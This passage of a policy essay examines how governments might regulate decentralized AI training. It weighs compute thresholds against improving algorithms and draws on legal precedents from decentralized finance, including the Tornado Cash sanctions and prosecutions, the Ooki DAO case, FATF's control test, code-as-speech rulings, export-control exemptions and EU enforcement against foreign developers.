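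These benefits are plausible but mostly unproven. The four runs in the table did not depend on private records, and Covenant and Pluralis trained mainly on public web text. Ownership also depends on more than who supplies the chips. Contributors to Covenant-72B received tokens, but the dispute in April suggests they had little say over the network. The hospital project might be more useful, and it would involve named institutions that could meet a standard.

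### Does governing compute mean governing every computer?

A skeptic might argue that if people can train a powerful model on any collection of computers, then limits on compute require governments to watch all computers, which would be intolerable even if it worked. Epoch AI makes the milder claim that decentralized projects limit which models a regulator can reach through large data centers.

The strong version of this claim does not fit the runs so far. Pluralis's 330 contributed machines, together with the company's own, supplied about 1/400 of the EU's compute threshold in 40 days. Reaching the threshold in the same time would take more than 100,000 such machines, and nobody could recruit that many people in secret. Covenant needed fewer participants but much more expensive chips, which come from a few suppliers. Regulators can leave home computers alone and still notice most attempts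 at a very large run. Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication training does not reduce the compute a model needs, and that big companies can adopt any improvement themselves, so export controls and other limits on chips still matter.

The skeptic has a better case about the future, because better algorithms keep weakening compute limits. At the rate that Scher and colleagues estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 81 in four years:

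(4.8 × 10²³) × 81 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A run the size of Covenant-72B in 2030 could then produce a model that would take almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, well above the EU's threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep such models covered, but they would eventually be licensing university laboratories and hobbyists, as the skeptic warned. If they leave the threshold unchanged, groups that don't have to do a safety assessment will produce models as capable as those that once required one.

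Compute rules can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability more easily than they can prevent it. The value of a delay depends on how well defenders use it. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene in decentralized AI at all if it stays far enough behind the frontier and defenses are ready in time.

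## Whom can the law hold responsible when software has no operator?

A government that intervenes needs somebody to order, fine or prosecute. Courts have rarely had to identify that person for an open AI model, but they have more experience with decentralized finance (DeFi), in which programs on a blockchain exchange, lend or move cryptocurrency without a bank. A US appeals court has stopped the government from sanctioning programs that nobody can control, but other courts have held people and groups responsible for running or governing DeFi services.

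### The Tornado Cash sanctions

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It consists of smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a shared pool, receives a secret password and later uses it to withdraw the same amount to a new address. Everyone in that pool deposits and withdraws the same amount, so if enough people use it, outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits.

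A group that included Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev put the first contracts online in 2019. They could change the pools until 2020, when they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then, nobody has been able to alter or remove the pool contracts. The developers also created a token, TORN, whose holders could vote on optional features but not on the pools.

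On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, including one who had used it to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on 26 November 2024. Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, explained that the sanctions law lets the president block foreigners' "property", which means something a person can own. An owner can normally keep others out, but nobody could stop anyone from using Tornado Cash's smart contracts. The sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money, because the smart contracts kept running.

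The ruling protects only the unchangeable contracts, which Willett distinguished from those that Tornado Cash's developers could still disconnect. Paul Hastings, a law firm, notes that the court did not decide whether Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organization. Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to the law firm Steptoe. Semenov stayed on the list, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, in *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

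The decision gives developers a reason to give up control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that keeping the power to upgrade a project's contracts may expose those contracts to sanctions, although developers need that power to fix faults. An AI law would create the same incentive if its duties applied only while a developer controlled the model, because the developer could end those duties by publishing the weights. Legislators can avoid this by attaching duties to the release, as California does with its release report.

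### The prosecution of Roman Storm

In August 2023 American prosecutors also charged the developers Storm and Semenov with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. On 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge and could not agree on the other two, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). He faces up to five years in prison. Prosecutors want to retry him on the undecided charges, and the judge has set the retrial for 26 April 2027. As of late August 2026 she had not ruled on his request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

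The conviction rests on a duty that existed before cryptocurrency. American law has long required businesses that move other people's money to register or get a license. Prosecutors argued that Storm helped run a service around the code and profited from it, so they did not have to persuade the jury that writing the code was itself a crime. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime, but the department still asked for the retrial.

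A Dutch court went further in May 2024, when it sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months for money laundering. It held the makers responsible for how Tornado Cash worked even though they could no longer change the pools. Pertsev appealed. If other courts followed this reasoning, publishing software irrevocably would not protect its authors from liability for its design.

Some in Congress want to protect developers by law. MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* reports that Senator-elect Andy Barr called for such protection on 1 December 2026. The CLARITY Act, a broad cryptocurrency bill, had failed to advance in the Senate in September on a vote of 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed.

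### Ooki DAO

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group whose members govern software by voting with tokens. In August 2021, a company called bZeroX handed Ooki DAO control of a trading platform where customers used borrowed money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. The company had held administrator keys that could change the code, pause trading and move funds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the platform beyond the reach of American law.

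The CFTC sued the DAO itself in 2022. The DAO had no office or directors, so the agency delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and through its online forum. The judge also had the agency serve the two founders, as token holders.

In June 2023 the court for the Northern District of California found for the CFTC in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). It treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who pursue a common purpose without setting up a company. Such a group counts as a "person" under the trading law. The DAO's token holders controlled the platform because their votes decided how to use the keys. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to close. It also ordered American web hosts and domain registrars to take the site down, according to The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023).

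The Ooki DAO case is a weak precedent because nobody defended the DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said anyone who appeared in court would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable. According to the CFTC, as quoted by the law firm Ifrah Law, people join the association when they vote their tokens to affect a decision. A token holder could therefore become a member by voting against an illegal proposal and avoid membership by never voting. Summer Mersinger, then a CFTC commissioner, dissented partly because this would discourage people from taking part in governance.

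Volunteers who voted on how to train an AI model could form an association in the same way. That argument is less necessary under New York's RAISE Act, which already covers groups of people acting in concert.

### Control or sufficient influence

FATF, which publishes the grey and black lists of countries, has developed a more general test. It applies its money-laundering rules to anyone who has "control or sufficient influence" over a DeFi service. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) describes control as the ability to make key decisions and lists signs of it on and off the blockchain.

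On the blockchain, a regulator can see votes, which addresses collect the income, and who can upgrade or pause the contracts, set fees, override price data or approve users. If fewer than 1 percent of wallets hold most of the voting power, their owners may be in control, and one person may own several of those wallets. Outside the blockchain, the regulator looks for a company that employs the main developers, runs the website, manages the money or decides what to build next. Someone who only contributes code, or whose tokens rise in value along with everyone else's, does not necessarily have control.

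Suppose five people hold the upgrade keys to a lending service, three of them work for one company, and that company also runs the website. The company is the obvious controller. If the key holders use pseudonyms and no company is visible, the rules still apply in principle, but FATF accepts that regulators may have to treat the service as unregulated in practice until they identify someone. If nobody can change the contracts or has sufficient influence in any other way, the service falls outside the rules. Regulators then have to work through the businesses around it, such as exchanges, banks, website operators and issuers of digital dollars, some of whom can freeze coins.

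Few states have put the test into practice. In FATF's 2026 survey, 26 of 142 had assessed the risks of DeFi, four had licensing or registration requirements for it, and two had licensed or registered a service. Only one reported enforcement action, according to the compliance company 21 Analytics. The report also says that 132 states had not identified any service in their territory that the rules covered. In its announcement, FATF (2026) describes 132 states as not having implemented the standard, a harsher reading because some of them may have no such service to regulate.

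The test would work fairly well for the AI training runs that organizers have publicized so far. It would point to Covenant AI for Covenant-72B and to Pluralis for Pluralis-8B. The poor record in finance has more to do with regulators' skills and effort. The 20 largest DeFi services account for more than 70 percent of activity, so regulators could have started with a short list. The list of large open-model projects is also short.

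### Who can be reached, and why

| Person | Legal theory | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Knowingly helped with a crime, or breached a duty that applied before release | Whoever trains and publishes the model |
| Maintainer | Can still change or stop the software | Whoever runs the training software or issues official updates |
| Funder | Directs the work or takes much of the income | An investor, or a network that pays contributors |
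| Token holder | Joined an association by voting | Someone who votes on a training run |
| Paid operator | Provides a service that the law regulates | A company that runs the model for customers |
| User | Committed the offense | Someone who attacks a hospital with the model's help |

Paid operators are the easiest to hold responsible. An appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, an older cryptocurrency mixer, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Maintainers and active funders come next, because they leave records of what they decided and paid for.

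Users commit the offense but are the hardest to find, and a theory of liability broad enough to cover them may also cover innocent people. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that a prosecutor caused a stir in court by implying that anyone whose money had mixed with criminals' money in Tornado Cash might also be liable.

Authors are in the most uncertain position. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Twitter v. Taamneh* that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers' organization the same service as everyone else. The publisher of a general-purpose model could make a similar argument about a stranger who misuses it, but someone who fine-tunes a model for a customer they know is planning an attack could not.

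Some newer laws therefore look at why a developer made a system. Since January 2026 Texas has banned developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material, and the British government proposed a similar offense in 2025 that also covers adapting a model for this purpose. These laws apply to both open and closed models, and they cover the author of a tool made for abuse but not the publisher of a general model that somebody else adapts.

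Victims may also be able to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective program can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product is still liable for the product's defects, so the victim of a faulty medical program would normally sue the company that sold it rather than the volunteers whose model it contained.

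In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled on a case that the picture agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, which publishes the weights of its image model Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because they did not store the photographs. But she held Stability, and not just the users who typed the requests, responsible for a limited trademark infringement, because early versions of the model sometimes produced pictures with Getty's watermark. Getty had dropped its complaint about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. A safety regulator could face the same problem of proving where a model was trained.

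### Source code as speech

American developers can also argue that the Constitution protects publishing code. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to publish it abroad, including online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing rules put too few limits on officials' discretion. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech.

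Governments can regulate code even when it is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had published a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, because the law targeted what the program did. Such a rule can stand if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

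Model weights are harder for a developer to defend as protected speech than source code. Programmers read and write source code, but no person writes weights or can learn much by reading them, and people download them mainly to run them. The developer can answer that researchers study weights directly, that publishing them is a normal part of publishing research, and that a model reflects many human choices about what it should say. Courts may well accept that releasing weights with a paper involves some protected speech, but a government would still have plenty of room to regulate weights because of their practical function.

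The form of the rule would matter. A requirement to test for help with biological weapons and publish the results resembles the kind of rule the court allowed in *Corley*. A requirement to get an official's permission before publishing resembles the licensing requirement in Bernstein's case, especially if the official could refuse without clear criteria or a prompt appeal. A rule against models that express certain political opinions would almost certainly fail.

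The Tornado Cash cases have not settled the issue. The six users also argued that the sanctions violated their freedom of speech, but they lost that argument in the lower court and did not appeal it. Storm's lawyers have raised the First Amendment in his case too.

### Published technology and export controls

American export rules generally do not apply to software or technology that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution, such as on a website open to everyone. A company can therefore post its model weights for anyone to download, including people in China, without a license. The Biden administration's short-lived control on model weights also excluded published ones.

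The exemption may give developers an incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. Suppose a company gives a powerful model only to verified hospitals and universities and forbids them to pass it on. Because the model is not available without restrictions, any future control on weights could apply to it. If the company posted the same file for everyone, the exemption would cover it. A government that wanted to encourage restricted releases would have to exempt them too.

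Officials can also change the exemption. The rules still cover some published encryption software, and since 2020 they have covered certain files that let a 3D printer or machine tool produce a gun, even if someone posts them online. The Commerce Department could make a similar exception to the exemption for models that fail a test for dangerous abilities. Developers would probably challenge that exception in court as a restriction on speech. It also would not cover a model that a foreigner publishes abroad, unless American export law applied to that model for some other reason.

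The sanctions law that Treasury used against Tornado Cash does not let the president ban the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and artworks. Courts relied partly on this limit in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. Whether a free file of model weights counts as informational material is unsettled, so a sanctions order against Chinese open models might fail even if Treasury could identify an owner.

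### When the developer is abroad

To make foreign developers easier to reach, Article 54 of the EU's AI Act requires them to appoint an authorized representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the Commission's AI Office. If the representative thinks the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

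The duty to appoint a local representative does not apply to open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. This reasonably spares a foreign university the expense when it publishes a small model. Moonshot would need a representative for Kimi K3 if the model's training compute passed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule is weakest for developers just below the threshold, because the Commission has no local contact to ask whether their figure is accurate.

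The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. If a developer ignores its duties, the Commission can also order it to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a recall would leave existing copies in use.

Fines are hard to collect abroad, because courts usually do not enforce another country's regulatory penalties. Cerqueira Da Costa cites Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search tool from photographs on the internet. Five European regulators fined it about €100 million in total, and it has refused to pay or delete Europeans' data. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. Personal liability could restrict where the directors can safely travel, but it would not get the data deleted.

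He concludes that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are entirely beyond the EU's reach because their developers have no European base and earn nothing from free downloads. This is too pessimistic about the EU's reach over companies. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, sells cloud services from data centers in Germany, so it has European assets and customers to lose. DeepSeek offers an app and paid access as well as free weights.

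Italy's dealings with DeepSeek show that regulators have more leverage over a developer when it runs a service. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek about its app. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model weights. A year later DeepSeek agreed with Italy's competition authority to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false. The company had a reason to negotiate because it wanted users for its service.

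A regulator can also turn to intermediaries. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The companies had to review the report but did not have to agree with it. A regulator could try the same with a model file on Hugging Face if the Commission had ordered the developer to withdraw it. None of these methods would work against a volunteer group that sells nothing, distributes its model through a file-sharing network, and is in a country that refuses to cooperate.

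### How far the comparison with finance holds

Before release, the people responsible for an AI model are easier to identify than those behind Tornado Cash were. A few programmers could write the mixer's smart contracts on ordinary laptops. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million in rented chips at the prices used earlier, and someone has to sign the rental agreements, pay the bills and decide what to train. Even a network that pays contributors in cryptocurrency leaves a record of the payments. Investigators can find most of these people before the model is finished, whereas the American government sanctioned Tornado Cash two years after its developers had given up control of the pools.

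Once an AI model has been released, the law has fewer ways to control its use than it has with Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash runs on a public blockchain, so investigators can see the money go in, and an exchange can refuse coins that come out. Criminals also usually have to convert cryptocurrency into something they can spend. A person who runs a downloaded model on a private computer makes no public transaction and can get advice from it without going through a bank. FATF's fallback of regulating the surrounding businesses therefore does not reach private copies.

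The two fields also differ in what a prosecutor can charge. Money laundering was already a crime, and moving other people's money already required a license, so the main dispute was whether those laws covered the new software. Most countries have no comparable law against publishing a dangerous general-purpose model. A prosecutor might identify everyone who trained the model and have nothing to charge them with, unless they had broken a specific duty or knowingly helped with a crime.
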